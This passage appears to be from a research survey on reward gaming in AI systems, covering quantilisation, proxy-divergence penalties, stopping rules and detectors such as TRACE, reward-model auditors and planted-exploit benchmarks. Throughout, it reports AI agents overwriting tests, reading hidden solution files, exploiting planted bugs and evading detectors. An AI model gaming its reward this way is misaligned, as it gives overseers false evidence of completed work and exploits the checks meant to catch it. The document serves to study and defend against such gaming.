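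The safety guarantee follows from a limit on how much more likely the quantiliser can make any action. If it keeps only the best 1 percent of actions, each surviving action becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. Suppose that actions do some hidden harm, never less than zero, that the proxy leaves out. The quantiliser's expected hidden harm is then at most 100 times that of the reference policy, or $1/q$ times if it keeps a fraction $q$ of actions. If the reference policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the quantiliser's chance is at most 1 percent. The designers don't need to know what the disaster would be or which actions would cause it. MIRI adds that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

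An agent can reach this worst case quite easily. Suppose that on a hard programming problem, the reference policy passes honestly in 5 trajectories out of 1,000, passes by overwriting the tests in another 5, and fails in the rest. The best 1 percent by test score is the ten trajectories that pass, half of which are gamed, so selecting by the proxy raises the rate of gaming from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. On an easy problem with 500 honest passes and the same 5 gamed ones, only about 1 percent of the passing trajectories would be gamed.

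Everitt and colleagues make this dependence explicit with their own version of quantilisation. Their agent explores, then picks a random state whose observed reward is above some threshold and stays there. They assume that high rewards are common and corrupt states are rare. If no more than one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent's long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step, out of a possible 1.

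They also tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Up to four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

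Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers actions that can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. The benefits can make a dangerous reference policy look harmless. Suppose half of its actions have a hidden value of +10 and half −10, so the average is zero. The actions with the higher proxy scores could be exactly the bad half, and a quantiliser that kept only them would average −10. If the hidden benefits have no limit, neither does this loss, and only plain imitation has a guarantee.

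Carey also compared quantilisation with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks, using records of people performing them. One was a pinball game in which a player can pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracted a penalty for this. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but received its proxy reward for leaning forward.

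On all three tasks, the quantilisers had better true scores than the agents that maximised the proxy. Only the strictest quantiliser, with $q$ at 1 percent, clearly beat imitation, and only on the hopping task. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous. The experiments support using the reference policy more than they support using the proxy to select from it.

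MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilisers handle badly. If an agent quantilises two successive decisions separately, each with $q$ at 1 percent, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. A coding agent makes many decisions in one task, so its designers would do better to quantilise whole trajectories. At the same $q$, they would have to generate about a hundred trajectories from the reference policy for every one they kept.

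### Staying where the proxy works

Quantilisation assumes nothing about the quality of the proxy, but designers usually have a reason for choosing it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) suggest in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everybody drives normally. An agent that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed learned to block the slip roads. Traffic on the main road then moved freely, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

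Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Such a proxy can be completely wrong about states that the policy never visits.

The chi-squared divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each combination of state and action, it takes the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's. It then averages these ratios, weighted by how often the new policy visits each combination, and subtracts 1. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically. If overwriting the tests were a single choice that the reference policy made 1 percent of the time and the new policy made every time, the divergence would be 99.

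Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and $T$ its gain in true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. If $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, the guarantee is

$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right).$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.4. With a divergence of 0.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. With a divergence of 1, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward might have fallen. The same increase in proxy score can therefore be good evidence of progress or hardly any, depending on how far the policy moved to get it.

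Improvement is harder to guarantee when the correlation is weak. The proxy gain $G$ is at most $\sqrt{D}$, and the guarantee is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 60 percent when $r$ is 0.8, but 87 percent when $r$ is 0.5. The guarantee also does not apply to a policy that does anything the reference policy never does.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this result to design a training penalty that grows with the divergence. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences already penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version, but they compare the probabilities of individual actions, and small differences between actions can add up. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference looked similar at each step, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy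 range. A penalty based on visit counts covers blood sugar levels as well as doses.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The penalised policies use the chi-squared penalty, and higher numbers are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
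| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Every policy trained without the penalty ended up worse than the reference it could have copied, while every policy trained with the penalty improved on the reference. In traffic control and insulin dosing, the penalised policy achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11 percent, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the reference. Staying close to the reference can therefore prevent very little or most of the possible improvement, and a designer without the true reward may not know how much is lost.

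These results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who lacked the true reward couldn't choose this way. The theory does recommend a strength, but calculating it requires $r$. The chi-squared penalty did work well over a fairly wide range of strengths, which makes choosing one easier. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was a larger model trained to predict human preferences. The researchers did not train a chatbot on it directly because they found that a chatbot optimised enough could game that model too.

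### Stopping training in time

Designers could also train on the proxy without any penalty and stop before further training lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in many small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

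They explain this geometrically, treating each possible set of visit counts as a point in space and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction where that reward rises fastest. The proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order if the angle between their arrows is zero, and in opposite orders if it is 180 degrees.

Training first moves the agent's visit counts roughly along the proxy's arrow. This also raises the true reward, as long as the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away. But an agent has limited time to divide among its actions, so the possible visit counts have an outer boundary. When training reaches that boundary, it has to move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but more slowly, and it may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, in which case further training lowers the true reward.

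To know when to stop, the designers need only an upper bound, $\theta$, on the angle between the two arrows, not the direction of the true reward's arrow. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, they should stop once training is about to move more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's arrow. The true reward's arrow could be 30 degrees away on the other side, in which case training would be moving more than 90 degrees away from it and lowering the true reward. The designers can recognise this point from the proxy alone, because it comes when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in visit counts drops below half its maximum. For other bounds, the fraction is $\sin\theta$.

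In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, this rule prevented the fall in true reward every time. They could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards themselves. The rule also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is designed to stop training as soon as any true reward allowed by the bound might fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

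Overestimating $\theta$ only makes training stop too soon. Underestimating it is more serious, because in the worst case the policy can be as bad as it would have been without the stopping rule. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose a large angle and accept what is lost by stopping early. In large environments they would also have to approximate the visit counts, which can take a lot of computation and give imprecise results.

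### Who vouches for the assumption

Someone has to find out whether the laboratory is safe, the reference policy is acceptable, or the angle is small, and this can take a lot of work. For example, the quantiliser with a 1 percent risk of disaster depended on a reference policy with a risk of 1 in 10,000. To be 95 percent confident that that policy's risk was no higher, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 of its actions and find no disasters. They would also have to be able to recognise a disaster, which requires some account of value.

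Estimating how well a proxy matches the true reward on average is usually much easier. A few hundred trajectories with trusted scores would often give a reasonable estimate of the correlation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, even if these are too expensive to use throughout training. In this best case for partial knowledge, people would carefully judge a sample of behaviour, then use the mathematics to extend their judgements to policies nobody had reviewed.

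However, a sample can easily miss the cases that matter most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure is very far from the goal. If enormous discrepancies are rare but not rare enough, optimising the measure can do harm. A few hundred ordinary trajectories might contain none of these discrepancies, and an agent that maximises the proxy has a reason to look for them.

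A trusted reference policy also becomes less useful as designers ask the agent to do more than the reference can. Human programmers are a reasonable reference for routine bug fixes. But if no programmer has ever solved a problem, a quantiliser based on their work has no solution to select, and Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does not cover a policy that finds one. The designers could let the agent go beyond the reference, but they would then need new verdicts on what it did.

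Karwowski and colleagues suggest one way to limit how many of those verdicts are needed. Training would start with a rough proxy and stop when, under the stopping rule, the remaining uncertainty about the true reward could matter. People would then supply more information, and training would resume with a better proxy. Apart from some initial exploration, they leave this to future work.

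## The view that gaming can be recognised by its own signs

Some researchers hope to detect reward gaming from marks it leaves in a system's behaviour, reasoning or activations, much as an accountant can often spot a false expense claim without knowing whether the trip was worthwhile. Such a detector wouldn't have to judge how good the result is, so developers could use it on tasks where nobody can judge that, or where judging takes too long.

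We have good reasons to expect gaming to show signs of its own. Systems usually learn to game a reward because gaming is easier than doing the task, so a system that games should need less work to earn its score. A gamed score also doesn't depend on the quality of the result, so it should stay high when the quality falls. The argument from paired worlds doesn't exclude such signs, because developers only need one that is reliable in the actual world.

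### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tried an early version of this idea because they had seen how suddenly gaming can begin. One of their traffic simulations, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, rewarded average speed. Agents with small neural networks let a car merge onto the main road, and only larger ones learned to hold it on the slip road. At that point the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply, so developers who had tested only small agents would have had no warning.

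The detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. Quantilisation uses a trusted policy to limit harm, whereas these detectors use it only as a standard of normal behaviour. At regular intervals during a run of the new policy, the detector measures how far apart the probabilities are that the two policies give to each possible action in the same situation. Its anomaly score is either the average of these distances over the run or their range.

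Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on 74 policies in five settings. One of the researchers had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. The table gives results for two of the detectors. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

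| Setting | Policies | Problematic | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, reward terms badly weighted | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the junction | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, reward terms badly weighted | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
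| Pandemic restrictions, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

All three detectors fell below 60 percent in at least one setting, and a developer would not have known in advance which one to use. The samples are tiny. In the first setting, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so putting one pair in the wrong order lowers a detector's score by almost 5 percentage points.

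Researchers also commonly rate detectors by precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of gamed cases that are flagged. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Pan and colleagues report the best F1 score each detector could reach with a threshold chosen in hindsight. In five of their fifteen results, this is the same score a detector would get by flagging every policy.

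The method's only information about value is that people approve of the trusted policy. That isn't enough to interpret a large distance from it, because a policy can differ by being worse or better. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents impose restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as gaming only because the true reward includes the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public can see much danger. A government that didn't mind that cost would call the same policy a success, although its distance from the trusted policy would be unchanged.

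### How little reasoning the answer needed

Effort is a more specific sign of gaming than strangeness. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) describes TRACE, a method for measuring effort in language models. These models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge who reads this text may miss the gaming, because a model can find its answer by a shortcut and still write a plausible derivation. TRACE therefore ignores the content of the reasoning and measures how much of it the model needed.

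The method takes a problem, the model's reasoning and the reward function used in training. It cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and calculated the share that earned the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that plots this share against the fraction of reasoning kept.

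Suppose two models earn these average rewards at five cut-off points:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gaming model | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The honest model and the gaming model both get full marks when they finish, but their areas are about 0.33 and 0.98, because the honest model needed most of its reasoning while the gaming model could have answered almost at once. TRACE treats a score as suspicious if it is above the model's average score before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the model was not gaming then.

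The researchers tested this by planting loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the reward function accepted any negative number. In one coding task, the prompt contained a solution. In another, any program containing the word "else" earned full marks.

Models trained on the negative-number loophole learned an exploit that is very hard to spot by reading their reasoning. They worked through the problem normally, then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. But when TRACE cut their reasoning short, the early answers were already negative.

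In one set of tests, the researchers trained a small model on problems with planted hints and tried to pick out its gamed responses. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score of almost 1, while a much larger language model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model stayed below 0.1. Two simpler signs, the length of the reasoning and the distance between the trained model and its starting point, did not work because they changed in much the same way whether or not the model was gaming. The result for distance also counts against detectors that rely on distance alone.

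TRACE can even help to find a loophole that nobody has described. The researchers trained a model on problems, about a quarter of which contained the disguised answer. They sorted its responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it correctly identified the ID number as the loophole. When they instead grouped the responses by the verdicts of the language model that read the reasoning, the comparison did not reveal the loophole. This is probably the best evidence that gaming has signs of its own, because the sorting used no information about what was wrong with the training data.

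TRACE still depends on two claims about value. The first is that the starting model behaves acceptably. If that model already copies hints, its average score is higher, and TRACE will miss some gaming later. The researchers suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples that people believe to be free of loopholes, but someone then has to examine those examples.

The other claim is that the designers want the model to solve the problem. In the disguised-ID task, the answer the model copies is correct, so a user who only wanted the right answer would have no complaint. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* treats copying as gaming because it defines the true reward to include a check that the reasoning is complete and sound. Designers can reasonably want this, but no measurement of the model's effort could reveal what they want.

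### Whether the score follows the content

If a score reflects quality, it should fall when someone damages the work and stay the same when someone changes only its appearance. In a stress test, evaluators make both kinds of change and check how the score responds.

The reward that accepts any program containing "else" shows how this could work. Suppose a program has a pointless "else" branch and gives wrong answers. Breaking its logic further leaves the score at 1, but deleting the pointless branch reduces it to 0. If a correct program is scored by tests that check its answers, breaking its logic loses the reward, and deleting a pointless branch leaves the score unchanged. Making this comparison doesn't require judging how good either program was beforehand.

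The test still requires someone to decide which changes affect quality. This is easy for a pointless branch in a program but harder for an essay, where breaking a long paragraph into a list might be decoration or might make the argument clearer. A tester who classed all such changes as decoration would treat a reward for clear presentation as a reward for gaming. The tester therefore still needs an account of value, but applies it to the list of permitted changes instead of the result, which is usually a smaller task.

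*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes a detector of this kind, but it is difficult to know how well it works. The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and described a combination of six detectors with a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. The January 2026 revision changed the title and introduced the stress tests. It reports identical precision and recall but describes the data differently.

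Two different methods are very unlikely to have made errors at exactly the same rates, so the figures are best taken as evidence about the six original detectors. Even there they need some care, because the first version's abstract gives them alongside a count of 15,247 training episodes, but they come only from the 2,156 that experts labelled. For the rest, the researchers counted an episode as gaming if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use those episodes to measure accuracy.

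The original design also relies only partly on gaming's own signs, because two of its six detectors take the true reward as an input. One looks for episodes with an abnormal ratio of proxy reward to true reward, and the other looks for a falling correlation between them. Five experts had agreed on a true objective for each environment over three rounds of discussion. The other four detectors look for odd patterns in the reward, unusual sequences of actions, implausible scores and tampering with the reward signal.

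The two detectors with access to the true reward mattered most. Removing either one lowered the combination's F1 score from 80 percent to about 76 percent, while removing any one of the other four lowered it by at most 1.3 points. Shihab and colleagues also tried three general-purpose anomaly detectors, which look for episodes that differ from normal ones. These had F1 scores between 65 and 70 percent. So signs alone were of some use, but information about the true objective improved the results, and the researchers list the need for a well-defined true objective as a limitation.

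### Signs inside the reward model

Many language models receive their reward from a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The reward model can give the same high score to an excellent response and to one that exploits its weaknesses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a difference between these two kinds of response in the reward model's activations just before it produces the score.

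They train a small classifier, the auditor, to read these activations and estimate the probability that a response is genuine. A second language model, the hacker, supplies examples of gaming by searching for responses that the reward model scores highly. But some of these responses may be good, so the researchers need a way to select the bad ones without reading them all.

For each prompt, they have one response that people preferred and one that people rejected. They treat the activations for each response as a point in space and draw an arrow from the rejected response to the preferred one, which gives the direction in which quality improved, at least for that pair. They draw a second arrow from the rejected response to the hacker's response and calculate $C$, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. $C$ is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

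They also calculate $G$, the amount by which the hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the hacker's reward isn't higher, $G$ is zero. The suspicion score is

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

A response is suspicious when it earns much more reward than the preferred response, but does so by moving in a different direction. For example, if the rejected, preferred and hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, then $G$ is 2. The suspicion score is then 0.2 if $C$ is 0.9, and 1.8 if $C$ is 0.1.

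That is a clever way to get labels with little effort, but it can mislabel an honest response that improves on everything in the preference data in a new way, because such a response would also have a high reward and an unfamiliar direction. The formula uses one human preference as a guide to what improvement looks like for that prompt, which is a fairly strong assumption about value.

The auditor's examples of genuine responses come from the same human preferences that the reward model learned from. If people tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong, the reward model would learn to score long answers highly, and the auditor would learn to classify them as genuine. Only a check from outside the preference data can correct this. Beigi and colleagues check the examples against ground-truth measures for each task "to reduce circularity".

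In the experiments, the auditor lowers the reward for responses it finds suspicious while a new model trains. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, ordinary training raised the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 3.8 to 56.9 percent, while training with the auditor raised it to only 18.4 percent. The model also solved slightly more problems on held-out tests when trained with the auditor, at 38.4 percent against 37.1. These results describe the trained model, so they give only indirect evidence of how often the auditor makes mistakes. GPT-4 decided which programs were gamed, so the rate of gaming also depends on another detector.

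The results across tasks are more relevant to the idea of a general sign. A hacker trained only to game coding tasks also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), though it was not rewarded for this. An auditor trained on one kind of gaming helped to suppress others. If different kinds of gaming share a sign that an auditor can detect, labels for one kind could help detect kinds that nobody has labelled. But all the kinds in these experiments exploited reward models, and a sign they share may not appear when a coding agent edits a test file.

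### Tasks where gaming is known by construction

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building the exploit themselves and recording whether an agent uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) do this with text-based games such as Wordle, Battleship and the Tower of Hanoi. They give each agent a simulated file system and plant exploits in it. A program checks the agent's actions against a fixed rule, so no person or language model has to interpret them.

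There are four exploits:

- A hidden file contains the solution to the game. Reading it counts as gaming.
- The game's source code contains a bug that the agent can see and exploit.
- A hidden file contains the opponent's instructions. Reading it counts as gaming.
- The opponent sees the contents of another file on every turn, and the agent can write to it to influence the opponent's moves.

The next table gives the percentage of trajectories in which each model used the exploit, as published in May 2026. Each trajectory was three games in a row, and the average weights the four exploits equally.

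| Model | Hidden solution | Planted bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Influencing opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
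| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

The averages hide how much a model's behaviour varies between types of gaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the planted bug less than any other model but influenced its opponent far more than the others did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never opened a forbidden file but exploited the bug in more than a third of its trajectories. It therefore makes little sense to describe a model as having one general tendency to game.

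Small differences in the table also mean very little. The planted-bug column covers 25 trajectories per model, five for each of five games, so one trajectory changes a model's rate by 4 percentage points. With that sample size, a measured rate of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 23 to 59 percent.

In separate experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues made some of the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models then gamed more, which fits the idea behind TRACE that models take a loophole when it is easier than the task. Explicitly prohibiting gaming reduced it but didn't stop it. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had read the hidden solution once nearly always did so again.

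*ImpossibleBench* (2025) detects gaming by giving coding agents tests that contradict their instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires it to return 5 for 2 and 2. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have violated the instructions. The pass rate normally can't separate honest work from gaming, but here it measures gaming directly.

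These methods are attractive because the rule can be applied to any trajectory without error. But the designers built their account of value into the rule. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the hidden solution as gaming, even if an agent opens every file to see what is there and then ignores the solution. Passing a test that contradicts the instructions counts as gaming only if the instructions take priority over the tests. A programmer who found such a conflict might reasonably assume the tests were more up to date, especially since tests in real coding benchmarks often include requirements that the description omits.

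NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises evaluators that their scoring must measure what they intended and resist gaming. The same advice applies to evaluations of gaming. The clearest results come from the trials where Roth and colleagues told the models not to exploit anything, because nobody could then claim that the model had misunderstood.

Planted exploits also cover only the kinds of gaming the designers foresaw. If an agent finds a fifth exploit and wins with it, the monitoring program records the win as honest. A low rate in the table is therefore evidence that a model avoids those four kinds of gaming, and weaker evidence that it avoids others.

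### When honest work leaves the same marks

Measuring effort alone can fail to distinguish a good shortcut from gaming. Suppose the coding agent recognises a standard problem and writes the known solution without much thought. TRACE would show that it could have answered early, just as it would if the agent had copied the answer from a file. Training makes this confusion more likely, because a model that improves at a task should need less reasoning for problems that were once hard.

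Models also sometimes continue to reason after they know the answer, which raises the TRACE score on honest work. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and correcting for it, which should help if a model overthinks everything to a similar extent. They also warn that TRACE works badly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess from the options. It can't measure anything when a model writes no reasoning, and one small model in the coding experiments learned to earn its reward that way.

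Gaming can also take effort. An agent might spend most of its time finding out how to disable a test, and its reward would arrive only at the end, as it does for an honest agent. The TRACE paper tested a mild version of this by replacing the answer in the hint with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use the hint but eventually earned almost as much reward. It also had to write the calculation down, which made the gaming easier to spot for a language model reading its reasoning. Measuring effort and reading the written reasoning may therefore each catch some gaming that the other misses, at least when a model has to write down the steps of a complicated exploit.

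These signs are still useful for deciding which trajectories to review first. If gaming is ten times as common among trajectories with high TRACE scores as among the rest, reviewers should start with the high-scoring ones. They must then decide whether each one is a case of gaming, because a high score alone doesn't establish it.

### Running a detector and knowing that it works

People who disagree about whether detectors need an account of value are often talking about different tasks, either running a detector on a new trajectory or checking whether its verdicts are correct. Checking the verdicts requires more information than running the detector.

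| Method | Information needed to run it | Information used to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a trusted policy | A policy that people have approved | True rewards, and one researcher's labels based on them |
| TRACE | The proxy reward and a starting model that doesn't game | Tests without the loophole, or with a false hint |
| The six detectors of Shihab and colleagues | A true objective, for two of the six | Experts' labels for 2,156 episodes |
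| The auditor of Beigi and colleagues | A reward model and a classifier trained on human preferences | Held-out tests, reference answers and verdicts from GPT-4 |
| Planted exploits | A list of forbidden actions | The designers' judgement that those actions are violations |

The difference between using a detector and validating it is greatest for TRACE. Developers can run TRACE without knowing the loophole, but the researchers had to know it to show that TRACE catches gaming, because they labelled the responses by removing it. For the disguised answers, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and looked for models that then failed. This label is imperfect, because a model that could have solved the problem but trusted the hint would also fail.

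Defenders of the view can reply that the checking only has to be done once. A laboratory might label a few thousand trajectories and then run the detector on millions. That is an advantage over hiring someone to judge every result.

Checking a detector can take a lot of work, though. To be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than one gamed trajectory in twenty, developers would have to try it on about 59 gamed trajectories and see no misses. If one trajectory in a hundred involves gaming, they would have to review about 5,900 to find that many. They can't save work by reviewing only the flagged trajectories, because the misses are all among the unflagged ones.

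Comparing detectors with one another takes less work, but it can't replace these labels, because detectors that miss the same cases will agree on them. Gabor and colleagues compared their hidden tests, file checks and judges with each other and also with human review, and the human review makes the comparison informative.

Planted exploits make labels much easier to get, because every use of the exploit is a labelled example. Developers could run TRACE or an auditor on thousands of these examples and count the errors. The results would apply to real training only if natural gaming leaves similar signs, and the TRACE researchers expect real loopholes to be subtler than the ones they planted. Shihab and colleagues partly tested whether detection carries over to new cases by keeping whole combinations of environment and training algorithm out of the data they used to set up their detectors,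 but they had written the six categories of gaming in advance.

Kinds of gaming that nobody has thought of are the hardest to check for, because no labels for them exist. TRACE's discovery of the ID-number loophole suggests that signs can lead developers to something they had not anticipated. Someone then has to examine the group of suspicious responses and decide whether the model was cheating or had become quicker at the problems.

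## The view that the check belongs inside the objective

Developers who have a detector will want to use it in training as well as in review. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty whenever the detector flags a trajectory. Let $R$ be the proxy score, let $D$ be 1 if the detector flags the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. The system then trains on

$$R-\lambda D.$$

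This formula creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep the detector separate from the objective. If the detector is always right, the score and the penalty together form an adequate objective, and the designers could have trained on that from the start. If the detector is sometimes wrong, the system earns reward for finding the detector's errors. People who accept this argument conclude that designers should improve the objective or build systems that treat their objective more cautiously.

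With a perfect detector of gaming and a penalty of 1, the coding agent scores 1 for a correct program that passes the tests and 0 for an honest failure. If it overwrites the tests so that a wrong program passes, it scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is no better than failing honestly. A correct program that a faulty test rejects still scores 0, because the detector corrects only scores that are too high. Even this objective is therefore adequate only in the sense that the agent gains nothing by gaming.

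Now suppose the detector catches 90 percent of gamed trajectories and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. Gaming earns an average reward of 0.1. If the agent solves a problem 20 percent of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.15 on average, which is more than gaming. If the agent solves it only 10 percent of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.05, which is less than gaming.

Doubling the penalty fixes this on average, since gaming then earns −0.8. But the detector's misses are unlikely to be random. If it always misses one particular trick, that trick earns the full 1 whatever the penalty is, and training will make the agent use it more often. A larger penalty only takes more reward away from honest work that the detector flags by mistake.

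Adding more checks makes such a trick harder for the system to find, but the system still trains on an imperfect reward function. Developers might combine a test suite, a learned reward model and a monitor that reads the system's reasoning, then train the system on the combined score. The reward model may still generalise badly to unfamiliar work, and the monitor may miss reasoning that disguises what the system is doing.

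The theorem of Skalse and colleagues about unhackable proxies also applies here if the flag depends only on the agent's state and action, because $R-\lambda D$ is then an ordinary reward function. They also show that designers usually can't make a proxy safe by leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, and a yes-or-no flag ignores nearly all such distinctions. We would need experiments to find out how often a system in training will exploit a detector.

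### Measuring less than the designers care about

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward gaming is the normal result of training on any evaluation that measures fewer things than the designers care about. They take the idea from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for example, has a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier comparison with economics by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who in 2019 interpreted the reward as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't settle everything the parties care about.

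Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation measures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
- When an agent can combine tools, the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

Their main result needs only the first four, plus the assumption that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. Part of each weight comes from the evaluation and part from the designers' real objective, which the agent has partly absorbed. The share that comes from the evaluation is the alignment gap, $a$. If a dimension is worth $w$ to the designers and the evaluation gives it a weight of $r$, the agent's weight is $ar+(1-a)w$. If the evaluation doesn't measure the dimension, the agent's weight is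 only $(1-a)w$.

Suppose the coding agent divides one unit of effort between making a program correct and making it readable. The designers give each a weight of 1. An effort of $e$ produces quality $\sqrt e$, so returns diminish. An even split is best, with a total value of $2\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.414.

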